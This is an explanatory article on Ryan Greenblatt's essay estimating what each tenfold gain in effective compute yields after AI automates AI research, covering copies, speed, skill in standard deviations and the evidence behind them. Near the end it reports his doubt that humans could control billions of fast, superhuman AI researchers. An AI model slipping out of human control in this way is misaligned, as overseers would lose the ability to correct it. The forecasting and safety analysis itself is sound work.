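# Ryan Greenblatt's "What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?"

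## What question does the post ask, and in what units?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted the essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* on the organisation's blog and the forum LessWrong on 24 June 2025. The essay concerns a possible future in which AI systems have taken over AI research from people. AI might improve much faster after that point, and estimates of how much faster are often given as a multiple of computing power. Greenblatt tries to translate that multiple into something like a workforce, described by how many AI researchers a company could run, how fast each would think, and how good each would be compared with the best humans.

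Greenblatt opens the essay by warning that it is "more speculative and confusing than my typical posts", and he thinks more effort would have improved it substantially. It had sat in his drafts for a long time, and he published it because he sometimes wanted to refer to its arguments. Its numbers are best guesses, and he puts "huge error bars" on the most important one, the gain in skill.

### Effective compute

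An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of a million. OOMs add when factors multiply, so a tenfold gain followed by a hundredfold gain is three OOMs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More of it generally gives a more capable model. A better training method also gives a more capable model, because it gets more out of each operation. Effective compute measures both kinds of gain in the same unit. Greenblatt takes his definition from the research group Epoch AI, whose paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measures an innovation by the increase in scale a developer would need to get the same performance without it.

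Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, and its researchers then find a method that reaches the same performance with 10^24. The method is worth one order of magnitude (OOM). If the company uses 10^25 operations with the new method, it should get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 10^26. Its effective compute has risen tenfold without any new chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this as a formula, in which effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

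Gains from better algorithms, data and training methods are software progress. The rest of the growth in effective compute comes from buying more or better chips. A month before the essay, in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year and that algorithmic progress was equivalent to about 4.5-fold growth a year. Together, these imply that effective compute grows roughly 16-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs.

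Other estimates of the software part vary. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain a year. The study covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the gain at about sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. On these central figures, an OOM of software progress has recently taken between one and two years (this calculation is not in Greenblatt's post).

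Effective compute is a less exact unit than it looks, partly because some methods help more as training runs get bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The improvement is worth 0.04 OOMs at the smaller scale and 0.6 OOMs at the larger. Other methods, such as distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, reach an existing level of ability with less compute but don't raise the highest level within reach. Greenblatt accepts both points. He thinks efficiency at a fixed level of ability is easier to improve at first than the frontier is, and he notes that recent algorithmic gains were much larger in mathematics and competition programming than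 elsewhere. He still finds effective compute a useful baseline. The distinction between efficiency and frontier ability matters for his question because a million-fold cut in the compute needed to match an old model would let a company run many more copies without making them more skilled.

### Why the count starts at full automation

Greenblatt starts counting when AI has fully automated AI research and development (R&D) inside an AI company. He defines this as the point at which the company could take all but a tiny number of people, say 5 or 10, off the work and, after a little time to adapt, slow its progress by less than 5%. He leaves a few people in because a company might otherwise fail the test over a minor chore that it had never bothered to automate while someone was around to do it.

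This point roughly marks the start of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Once AI systems do the research, they can improve their own software, and the improved systems can then do better research. If this loop makes progress accelerate without more hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

A forecaster can estimate how far AI would get in the first year of automated research by scaling up the past rate of progress in proportion to how much faster automated researchers would work than human researchers did. The estimate is in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which measure how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to achieve the same result. This unit doesn't show whether the resulting system would be slightly better than a top scientist or vastly better, which is the question Greenblatt wrote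 the essay to answer.

Greenblatt's median estimate for the first year is about six OOMs, assuming that people try to go as fast as possible. The essay assumes this number and does not derive it. In an earlier forum comment, he put the 25th percentile at 2.5 OOMs and the 75th at 12. The conversion from OOMs to abilities does not depend on this estimate, so a reader who expects three OOMs can still use it.

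Greenblatt also states the median as about five years of overall AI progress, since five years at 1.2 OOMs a year make six. This is easy to misread, because hardware growth would supply nearly half of those six OOMs in five ordinary years. Greenblatt's question is about six OOMs of software progress, which would take about nine years at 4.5-fold a year (again a calculation that is not in the post). He made much the same adjustment in a 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, saying that five years of AI progress would probably need around eight years of algorithmic progress.

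### Copies, speed and skill

Better algorithms can help in three ways. They can let a company run more copies of a model side by side. If a new method cuts the compute each copy needs to a third, the same chips can run three times as many. A method can also make each copy think faster, which helps most when every step of a job depends on the one before. Or it can make the model more skilled, so that it does things the old one could not do however much compute it had.

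These benefits compete to some extent. A smaller model is cheaper and faster but usually less capable. In practice the company (or, as Greenblatt remarks, really the AIs) would look for the best mix, taking diminishing returns into account. To give an intuition for the result, Greenblatt picks one combination without trying to find the best one. He speculates that it is on the possibility frontier, meaning that nobody could get more of one benefit without giving up some of another.

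A company has reasons not to put everything into skill. Greenblatt expects that it would have many weaker models that are cheap and fast anyway, and some work benefits more from many models than from smarter ones. The company also has to shorten its training runs to fit enough generations of models into one year, which pushes it towards smaller and faster models, at least for the intermediate generations.

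Greenblatt gave a further reason in a comment under the post. Many algorithmic advances make a model cheaper or faster without adding to its general ability, and a company that cared only about skill would come across these advances anyway but have no use for them. So it is easier to improve on several dimensions at once than to push much further on one. His preferred estimate is about 1.2 standard deviations of skill per OOM, alongside the gains in copies and speed. He thought aiming at skill alone might raise that to 1.3 or 1.4. Over six OOMs, giving up all the extra copies and speed would add only another 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations (a calculation from his figures).

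Mixing models also helps, since a slow, clever model working with a quick, weaker one can come close to a system that is both quick and clever. But some innovations probably raise skill only by using much more computing power each time the model runs, a complication that the comment mentions and the essay mostly neglects. If the important innovations work this way, more skill would mean fewer copies, and the trade-off could be very different.

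The comment also limits the estimates to better algorithms and to the period after full automation. Greenblatt would expect less benefit from spreading the gains around if a company simply had ten times as many chips. He also thought each OOM probably added substantially less skill for models at the level of mid-2025. This makes the figures hard to check, because a new model that improved by less than 1.2 standard deviations per OOM would not contradict them.

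### Rank and standard deviations

Skill is harder to measure than speed or the number of copies, which are both easy to quantify. Greenblatt measures skill in two ways, both by comparison with people in the same profession.

The simpler measure is an engineer's rank by ability among all the software engineers in the world, with the best ranked 1st. Moving from 1,000th to 100th is a tenfold improvement in rank, and so is moving from 100th to 10th. Greenblatt assumes that improvements by the same factor represent roughly equal gains, at least within the top quarter or so of the profession. He guesses that each OOM brings a 20-fold improvement in rank.

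No engineer can rank above number 1, so Greenblatt extends the scale with a thought experiment. He imagines ten Earths, each with its own population of engineers. The best engineer across all ten would be better than a typical Earth's best by about as much as that Earth's best is better than its 10th best. A hundred Earths would give another tenfold improvement in rank, and so on.

The second measure, which Greenblatt prefers, is the standard deviation (SD), a unit of spread. In a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes adult height fairly well, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the middle and about 95% within two. Someone one SD above the median, the person in the exact middle, has done better than 84% of the group. If ability follows this curve, we can convert any percentile into a number of SDs and so place an AI's exam result on the same scale as a person's.

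Greenblatt uses the example of a profession with 2 million members. The table's first two columns give his figures. The third, calculated from the normal curve, shows how much each additional SD improves a person's rank.

| SDs above the median | Position in a field of 2 million | Improvement in rank from the last SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th | – |
| 1 | about 300,000th | 3-fold |
| 2 | about 50,000th | 7-fold |
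| 3 | 2,700th | 17-fold |
| 4 | 63rd | 43-fold |
| 5 | best of 2 Earths | 110-fold |
| 6 | best of 500 Earths | 290-fold |
| 7 | best of 400,000 Earths | 770-fold |

The third column shows why there are two measures. Near the middle of a profession, moving up one SD is a modest step in rank because many people are bunched together there. Near the top, the same step passes almost everyone who is left. A fixed factor of rank per OOM and a fixed number of SDs per OOM can therefore give similar forecasts for an AI that is still among good professionals, but very different forecasts for one that has already passed the best.

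Both scales are based on human variation. Greenblatt guesses that this variation reaches its limit somewhere around seven to nine SDs above the median, barring aggressive genetic engineering, and past that point no human population, however large, would include the person described. He suggests that readers instead think of whatever underlying quality makes some people better than others at a job, and imagine more of it than any human brain could hold.

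## What does each tenfold increase buy, and what do six add up to?

### The rate of exchange

Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets a company run 3 times as many copies of its AI researcher, each working 1.25 times as fast. He guesses that each copy also becomes more skilled, by a factor of 20 in rank or about 1.2 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Together, the extra copies and speed multiply the amount of work the company can do by 3.75, before counting any gain in skill.

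Greenblatt gives some evidence for the 1.2 SDs, but he does not derive the 3 or the 1.25. A commenter asked for a rough justification of both, perhaps from the trend in running costs, but seems not to have received one.

A footnote about brain size may explain the 3. In it, Greenblatt says that an AI trained with ten times the compute needs only about three times as much compute to run. Developers usually split extra training compute between a larger model and more data, so model size grows with the square root of training compute, and the square root of 10 is about 3.2. Conversely, if a company uses a method worth one OOM only to match its old model, the new model is about a third of the size, and three times as many copies fit on the same chips.

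But this uses the whole OOM for copies, because the new model is only as good as the old one. If the company trains at full scale instead, the model is more skilled but no smaller. To get both 3 times the copies and 1.2 SDs, the company needs further advances that cut running costs by themselves. Greenblatt expects plenty of those, but the square-root rule can't be used to estimate how many.

Prices offer an outside check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running language models to reach a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for a mark-up, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a threefold fall each year. At Greenblatt's estimate of 4.5-fold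 algorithmic progress a year, an OOM takes about eighteen months. At the threefold rate, running costs would fall about fivefold in that time (this calculation is in neither work).

So a factor of 3 looks modest if skill stays fixed. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of testing a new model had stayed flat or risen, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Companies seem to have used much of the gain to make models more skilled. We therefore can't tell from the price data whether a company can get both three times the copies and a full step in skill from the same OOM.

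Researchers have not yet agreed on what a tenfold increase in effective compute provides. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear how a measure of software quality should weigh efficiency against capability, and they consider two extreme cases. If every improvement reduces the compute needed to run models, a tenfold gain in efficiency allows ten times as many automated researchers, all as skilled as before. If every improvement goes into capability, they assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Greenblatt's estimate is a guess at a mixture of the two cases, and it doesn't need that assumption because he treats skill as a separate quantity.

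### A million researchers at the start

Greenblatt guesses that at full automation a company could run the equivalent of 20,000 instances in parallel, each at 50 times human speed. Each would be about as good as the 10th best human AI researcher and, after some time to adapt, perhaps as good as the 100th best person in similar professions. Together they would do the work of a million researchers. Because each instance is so fast, they could also finish a long series of steps that each depend on the last much sooner than a million people working at normal speed.

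Greenblatt attributes only a factor of 5 in the speed to faster thinking. The other factors are 3 for working at all hours without getting tired, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the compute spent on each step or switching to a cheaper, faster model. These multiply to 60, which he rounds down to 50, partly because he worries that he is overestimating. He does not explain the figure of 20,000.

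Chan and colleagues use a different method and estimate a larger workforce. They start with the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI has the hardware to generate, about 10 trillion a day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in attempts of up to eight hours at AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million after allowing a factor of ten either way.

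The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million digital workers in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens make up a day's work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, whereas GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million to do a working day's worth of software tasks.

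Greenblatt's million falls inside Epoch AI's interval and below the range in Chan and colleagues. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models. An AI good enough to replace a company's research staff may well cost more, in which case a smaller workforce would make sense. But companies keep adding chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced worldwide over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Greenblatt's starting figure could easily be too low by a factor of ten, and his final figure would then be too low by the same factor.

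### Four billion workers after six OOMs

Six tenfold gains multiply the number of copies by 3^6, or 729, and the speed by 1.25^6, or about 3.8. Greenblatt rounds these up to 1,000 and 4. The last column of the table does not use his rounded figures.

| | At full automation | After six OOMs, in the post | After six OOMs, unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million | 14.6 million |
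| Speed relative to a human | 50x | 200x | 191x |
| Equivalent human workers | 1 million | 4 billion | 2.8 billion |

The rounding adds more than 40% to the workforce, but this is small compared with the uncertainty in the starting figures. With or without the rounding, the company would have billions of workers, and could replace each group of about 200 with one worker that thinks 200 times as fast.

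A workforce 4,000 times as large would not make progress 4,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, or find that the most valuable research is hard to split up. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell similarly argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, our ability to divide, coordinate and recombine their work may limit progress. High speed reduces this problem, since work can be divided among 20 million fast instances instead of 4 billion slow ones, but doesn't remove it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, so much depends on how skilled each instance is.

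### Two answers on skill

Greenblatt's two measures of skill give very different results. The next table applies both to a typical research profession of 2 million people, in which the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. The numbers of Earths under both models, and the SDs above the median under the rank-order model, come from the normal curve.

| | Rank-order model | SD model |
|---|---|---|
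| Gain per OOM | 20-fold in rank | 1.2 SDs |
| Starting point | 100th best human | 1 SD below the best human |
| Gain over six OOMs | about 8 OOMs of rank | 7.2 SDs |
| Equivalent human | best of a million Earths | best of more than 10^21 Earths |
| SDs above the median | about 7 | about 11 |

The starting points agree because the 100th best of 2 million people is about 1 SD below the best. In AI research, the instances start higher, at 10th best (half an SD below the best), and finish correspondingly higher.

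The two models diverge because a fixed step in SDs corresponds to a larger improvement in rank the more capable the AI already is. An AI about 1.5 SDs above the median ranks roughly 130,000th in the profession, and improving by either 20-fold in rank or 1.2 SDs brings it to around 7,000th. For an AI level with the best human, 1.2 SDs corresponds to about a 1,000-fold improvement in rank, and by the last of the six OOMs it corresponds to about 300,000-fold. The rank-order model therefore adds only about half an SD per OOM over this range.

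Greenblatt gives a general formula for each model, where E is effective compute in OOMs and *a* is a constant. In the rank-order model, the fraction of humans better than the AI is 10^(−*a*E). In the SD model, it is roughly 10^(−(*a*E)²), because the tail of a normal curve shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance from the middle. Doubling E therefore doubles the exponent in the rank-order model and quadruples it in the SD model. He adds that one could consider many other tail shapes.

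Greenblatt bases his preference for SDs on the board game Go. He thinks the best Go program developers could train with 10^25 operations might be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute beyond the point at which programs began to beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could match it. Under the rank-order model, progress above the human range would be too slow to produce such a large lead.

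The strength of the argument depends on where the program falls in that range. At 20-fold per OOM, the rank-order model reaches the best of a billion Earths after about 7 OOMs, while the SD model reaches it in fewer than 3 for a field of 2 million (calculations from his figures). So the SD model passes the test throughout Greenblatt's range, but the rank-order model passes only near the top. Go may also be an unusually favorable case, because a program that hardly ever blunders can win almost every game even if its typical move isn't much better than a champion's, and much of research has no opponent to take advantage of a blunder.

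Greenblatt concedes that the rank-order model may fit better right around the level of top humans. He expects the SD model to predict progress that is too fast there, based on how long AI has taken to cross the human range in the past. He does not combine the two models. If the first two OOMs followed the rank-order model and the other four followed the SD model, the AI would finish about 10 SDs above the median, compared with 11 under the SD model alone. Most of the disagreement is therefore about progress beyond the best humans, where there are no people to compare the AI with.

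### How good a unit is the standard deviation?

Greenblatt thinks the limit of human variation lies 7 to 9 SDs above the median. The rank-order model ends near the bottom of that range, so its AI would be roughly as able as the most extreme person who could exist. The SD model ends above the range. To picture that result, he suggests taking the difference between the median member of a profession and the best, adding it again on top of the best, and then adding one more SD. He thinks this is probably well outside what any human could be, "but perhaps not by a huge qualitative margin", at least on most tasks.

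Greenblatt also admits to mixing two kinds of SD. He estimates the gain per OOM using tests such as the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose scores reflect the spread of a broad population, but he applies the estimate within a profession. People in a demanding profession probably differ less than people in general, so one SD in the broad population could be more than one SD within the profession. He thinks this matters little compared with his other sources of error.

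AI abilities are also too uneven for a single number to capture. An AI can take over a profession only when its weaker skills are good enough, and by then its stronger ones may be far ahead. Greenblatt expects that an AI that matches top experts overall might already be radically superhuman at some parts of the job. A rating such as "1 SD below the best human" is therefore an average over tasks on which the AI may be anywhere from mediocre to superhuman.

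A deeper objection is that SDs may not measure equal steps of ability. A test can rank people, but it can't show that the gap between the 50th and 84th percentiles represents as much ability as the gap between the 84th and the 98th. Both gaps are one SD because we assume that ability follows a normal curve. IQ scores work this way, with 15 points to the SD by convention. The assumption does little harm when we compare people, but adding up six OOMs at 1.2 SDs each makes sense only if every SD is the same amount of ability. Greenblatt acknowledges that we probably won't have great measures of ability even within the human range.

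More ability doesn't always produce much better results. A proofreader who already catches almost every error, for example, has little room to improve. Greenblatt accepts that in some fields an AI 6 SDs better than the best human might not perform much better. He suggests checking this by comparing what the best people in a field achieve with what merely good ones do, say those 2 SDs above the mean, and extrapolating.

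AI research does well on this check, because the best research scientist at an AI company appears to get far more out of the company's computing power than the median one does. Returns to ability therefore seem to be large even at the top of the human range, and Greenblatt infers that they probably don't vanish immediately above it. But 6 more SDs is further than the 5 between the median and the best human, and he finds it plausible that "diminishing returns bite hard only a bit beyond the human range", which couldn't be detected by comparing humans. Even so, a limit in one field might not constrain an AI's achievements much, since the AI could often reach the same goal another way.

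### What such a workforce could do

Using the SD model's answer, Greenblatt interprets the result as 4 billion workers, similar to the number of humans, each much better than the best human. He thinks they would vastly outcompete the rest of the world at cognitive work, and therefore in any field limited mainly by the amount, speed or quality of thinking. He believes this includes most fields we care about.

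Greenblatt estimates about a 50% chance that the AI systems could, within a year, bring about technological change as great as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects atom by atom. He assumes no further progress in AI, though the systems could build much more computing hardware along the way, for instance to run simulations. He is very uncertain about the estimate and says his view could change a lot.

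The main reason for a lower figure is that much technological progress takes more than thinking. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. A workforce 200 times as fast as humans would still have to wait for a furnace to heat or a cell culture to grow. Greenblatt's 50% therefore also depends on how far better planning and simulation could replace physical trials, which his exchange rate does not cover. He doubts that humans could control AI systems this numerous, fast and skilled.

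## Where does the figure of about one standard deviation per tenfold come from?

Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute is a judgment based on four comparisons. Two compare language models with people who took the same exams or entered the same contests, and suggest about 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase. The other two, which involve human brains and a program that learned to play Go, suggest several times as much.

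### Exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt compares the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams written for people. He converts each model's percentile into standard deviations (SDs) on a normal curve and takes the difference. For example, a rise from the 40th percentile to the 83rd is a gain of 1.2 SDs, from a quarter of an SD below the median to almost one SD above it. He uses the version of GPT-4 that can't read images, because GPT-3.5 couldn't either.

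GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. But OpenAI seems to have made GPT-3.5 smaller than was ideal for its training budget, presumably to keep running costs down, so the gap in effective compute is somewhat larger. Greenblatt estimates this gap at 10- to 30-fold, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs. The last column divides his gains by that range.

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | SDs per OOM |
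|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 1.2 SDs | 0.8–1.2 |
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 SDs | 0.3–0.5 |
| GRE quantitative (graduate school entrance) | 1.0 SDs | 0.7–1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SDs | 0.9–1.4 |
| AP Calculus (advanced high school course) | 1.9 SDs | 1.3–1.9 |

The average gain is 1.2 SDs, or 0.8 to 1.2 per OOM, but the largest gain is almost four times the smallest. Some of that spread comes from the exams. GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on GRE verbal, so that exam may understate its improvement. Each exam also has different candidates, and an SD among would-be lawyers isn't the same amount of ability as an SD among high school students. Exams probably also overstate language models' ability, since the models have read far more textbooks than any candidate, and it's unclear how well gains on exams predict gains at research.

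### Reasoning models in programming and mathematics contests

Greenblatt also compares three successive OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, and on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that the step from o1-preview to o1 was about as large. He adds that the gaps between models look more like a constant number of SDs than a constant factor in rank.

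OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) places o3 among the best human competitors, although the very best still solved more problems across 12 test contests. The paper also shows how much a result can depend on running the model many times. On one problem, only 57 of o3's 1,162 attempts were correct, so ten attempts picked at random would have included a correct one about 40% of the time. OpenAI ranked all the attempts and kept ten, which included a correct one. Some of a contest rating may therefore come from compute spent running the model, which an estimate per OOM of training compute leaves out.

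A commenter also objected that the tenfold steps refer only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. If this stage used as much compute as pretraining for o3, a tenth as much for o1 and a hundredth as much for o1-preview, total training compute would have only doubled from o1-preview to o3. Based on the commenter's figures, a gain of 2 SDs from that doubling works out to almost 7 SDs per tenfold increase in total training compute.

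Greenblatt replied that his estimate was probably only a little too low. He thinks reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement on problems like these, and that o1 had far less of it than was ideal. If OpenAI had scaled up both stages of training in the best proportions, he would have expected similar numbers. He also saw a case for lowering the estimate, because gains from reinforcement learning were fairly easy to find and later orders of magnitude might bring less.

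I would expect a bigger problem to be the choice of subjects.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Contest results may therefore overstate progress in research, where it can take months to find out whether an idea was good.

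### Brain size and IQ

People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests on average. Greenblatt takes one standard deviation (SD) of brain size to be about 12% more volume and associates it with 0.3 SDs of IQ. Multiplying 1.12 by itself about 20 times gives a factor of ten, so a brain ten times the normal size would be 20 SDs larger. At 0.3 SDs of IQ for each, the gain is 6 SDs of IQ. If brain volume corresponds to training compute, this is the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute.

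But volume may correspond better to the size of a model. Model size grows with the square root of training compute, so one OOM of compute adds only half an OOM of size, and the gain falls to 3 SDs. Larger brains may also have more connections per neuron, in which case compute would grow faster than volume. Chimpanzees, whose brains are smaller than ours, do seem to have fewer connections per neuron in the neocortex.

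| How compute grows with brain volume | Extra compute per SD of brain size | SDs of IQ per OOM, in the post | SDs of IQ per OOM, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 12% | 6 | 6 |
| Halfway between proportion and square | 19% | 5 | 4 |
| With the square | 25% | 3 | 3 |

The middle row of the post contains an error. At 19% more compute per SD, an OOM is about 13 SDs of brain size, and 13 times 0.3 is about 4, not 5. Greenblatt's guess from this method is 4 to 5 SDs. His guess is below 6 partly because running a brain ten times as large takes ten times as much compute, whereas running an AI with ten times the training compute takes only about three times as much.

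The correlation of 0.3 is uncertain. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people because earlier reviews had reached considerably different estimates. If the correlation were 0.2, the 6 SDs would fall to 4 and the 3 SDs to 2.

A correlation also doesn't show that extra brain tissue causes higher IQ. Greenblatt points out that ageing shrinks the brain and lowers IQ in other ways, and that harmful mutations might do both as well. Genetic studies help somewhat. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* uses inherited differences as a natural experiment, and reports that genes for a larger head in infancy are associated with better test performance, independently of environment. *Intelligence, educational attainment, and brain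 structure in those at familial high‐risk* cites a genetic correlation of 0.29 between IQ and the volume inside the skull. That correlation could reflect a direct effect of size, or genes that affect size and intelligence separately. Neither result comes from comparing siblings, which would remove many of the differences between families.

Even if the correlation were purely causal, it would be a weak guide to the effect of a tenfold change. Nearly everyone's brain volume is within 3 SDs of the average, which at 12% per SD is between 0.7 and 1.4 times the average. The calculation extends the slope from that twofold range to brains far larger than any human's. Greenblatt doesn't put much weight on the calculation, though it raises his best guess.

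### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. Greenblatt used a published graph of its Elo rating, a score that predicts how often one player will beat another. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program's rating rose from about 2400, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to about 4000, somewhat better than the best. In a field of 100,000 to 1 million players, this is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations. The program used a little under three times as much compute to get there, so a tenfold increase would bring about 4 standard deviations.

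A single run can make progress look too fast. Developers usually take smaller learning steps towards the end of training, which can raise performance quickly, and the model may be the wrong size for the compute used. A fair comparison would use several runs, each with the best model for its amount of compute, but Greenblatt had no such data. The final AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, crossed the human range much more slowly.

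The program also searches through possible moves before it plays. Greenblatt thinks the gain might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without this search, and he isn't sure which version is the better analogy for research. His overall range from Go is 2 to 4 SDs.

The longer history of game-playing programs suggests a lower figure. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes work by Katja Grace, who found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If computing power doubled every two years, hardware alone would have added about 7.5 OOMs of compute over those fifty years. The worst and best of a million players are about 9.5 SDs apart, so the gain was around 1.3 SDs per OOM, or less once we count better software. This rough estimate is much closer to the figure for language models than to the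 one for the single AlphaGo Zero run.

### From about 1 to 1.2

Greenblatt doesn't calculate 1.2 from these results. He relies mostly on the results for language models, because he expects automated research to extend their trend at first. He then adjusts upwards. In a comment, he explained that the brain comparison makes much higher figures plausible, and that the o1 and o3 results may be slightly low because they count only reinforcement learning.

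His other reason is that the estimate applies after full automation. If AI has automated research, that is some evidence that effective compute brings large gains in skill. This evidence would be weaker if automation took many more orders of magnitude of effective compute than people expected, since that would suggest each one brought a smaller gain.

Greenblatt also said he would be sympathetic to a lower figure, even at full automation, especially without a major change of method. Lowering the estimate from 1.2 to 1.0 reduces the gain over six OOMs from 7.2 to 6 SDs, which matters less than most of the other uncertainties. At 4 SDs per OOM, the gain would be 24 SDs, and comparisons with human ability would mean very little.

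### Checks from readers and later results

One reader made an estimate from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Its results rank models against expert virologists, so it comes closer than a school exam to the comparison within a profession that Greenblatt needs. GPT-4 Turbo scored at the 43rd percentile of experts, and o3, released in April 2025, scored at the 94th. A line fitted to the results of six models rises by 0.9 SDs a year. If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, that is 0.75 SDs per OOM.

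The reader dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it in November. With the later date, the same six results give about 1.1 SDs a year, or 0.95 per OOM (a recalculation from the reader's figures). Moving one date by five months changes the estimate by a quarter, so six models are too few to distinguish 0.75 from 1.2.

Another comment based its estimate on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its "wild" guess was that each doubling in length is worth 0.7 SDs, which gives about 1.2 SDs a year, or 1 per OOM. These figures imply that length doubles roughly every seven months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months, which would raise the gain to 2.1 SDs a year. But effective compute may also have grown faster over that period, so the gain per OOM need not have risen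 as much. The commenter doubted that the conversion meant much, because AI systems were still worse than mediocre professionals and had a very different mix of skills.

A later LessWrong post argues for about 3 SDs per OOM. It estimates that models typically go from solving 10% of a benchmark to solving 90% over about one OOM of effective compute. A person's chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs. If the two rises are equivalent, the human range from 3 SDs below average to 3 SDs above spans about two OOMs. The post treats anything from 25 to 100 IQ points per OOM as possible.

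The comparison depends heavily on benchmark design. As one commenter objected, designers choose questions that current models can't all answer, so how fast scores rise partly reflects that choice. A more direct measurement in the same post gives a lower figure. On an IQ test kept offline so that models wouldn't have seen the answers, the best score rose by 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026. That is 1 to 1.3 SDs a year, or 0.8 to 1.1 per OOM at Greenblatt's rate of growth in effective compute. The author treats this as a lower bound because models' uneven abilities lower their total score.

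Newer models are also harder to compare with human scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, where a score of 31% is better than the median expert answering questions in their own specialty. Every model in the comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, but the median alone doesn't show how many SDs above it those scores are. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale to overcome the limits of individual ones, but the scale compares models with each other, not with a human profession.

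### Extrapolating from the human range

Greenblatt offers a second method that doesn't use effective compute. It measures how long AI takes to go from the level of a median researcher at an AI company to the level of the best few, and assumes that progress then continues at the same rate.

Suppose this median-to-best gap takes two years at the ordinary pace, and the first year after full automation brings five years' worth of progress. AI would then improve by 2.5 gaps. In a field of 2 million, Greenblatt places the company's median employee at 1.5 SDs above the field's median and its best few researchers at 4.5. The gap is therefore 3 SDs, and AI would improve by 7.5 SDs.

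This is very close to the 7.2 SDs from the first method, but the agreement depends on the example's assumption that the gap of 3 SDs took two years. That assumption implies 1.5 SDs a year, which at 1.2 OOMs a year is 1.25 SDs per OOM, so the example in effect assumes the figure it appears to confirm. If the gap took four years, the result would be 3.75 SDs, and if it took one year, 15 SDs.

Anyone measuring the gap would also have to allow for AI already speeding up research while the gap is being crossed. In Greenblatt's example, AI reaches the median employee's level at the start of 2027 and full automation at the start of 2028, with progress during 2027 running at three times the ordinary pace. Crossing the gap therefore takes one calendar year but three ordinary years' worth of progress. Five more ordinary years' worth would then bring 1.7 times the gap, or 5 SDs. Without the correction,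 the calculation would count the speed-up twice and give five times the gap, or 15 SDs.

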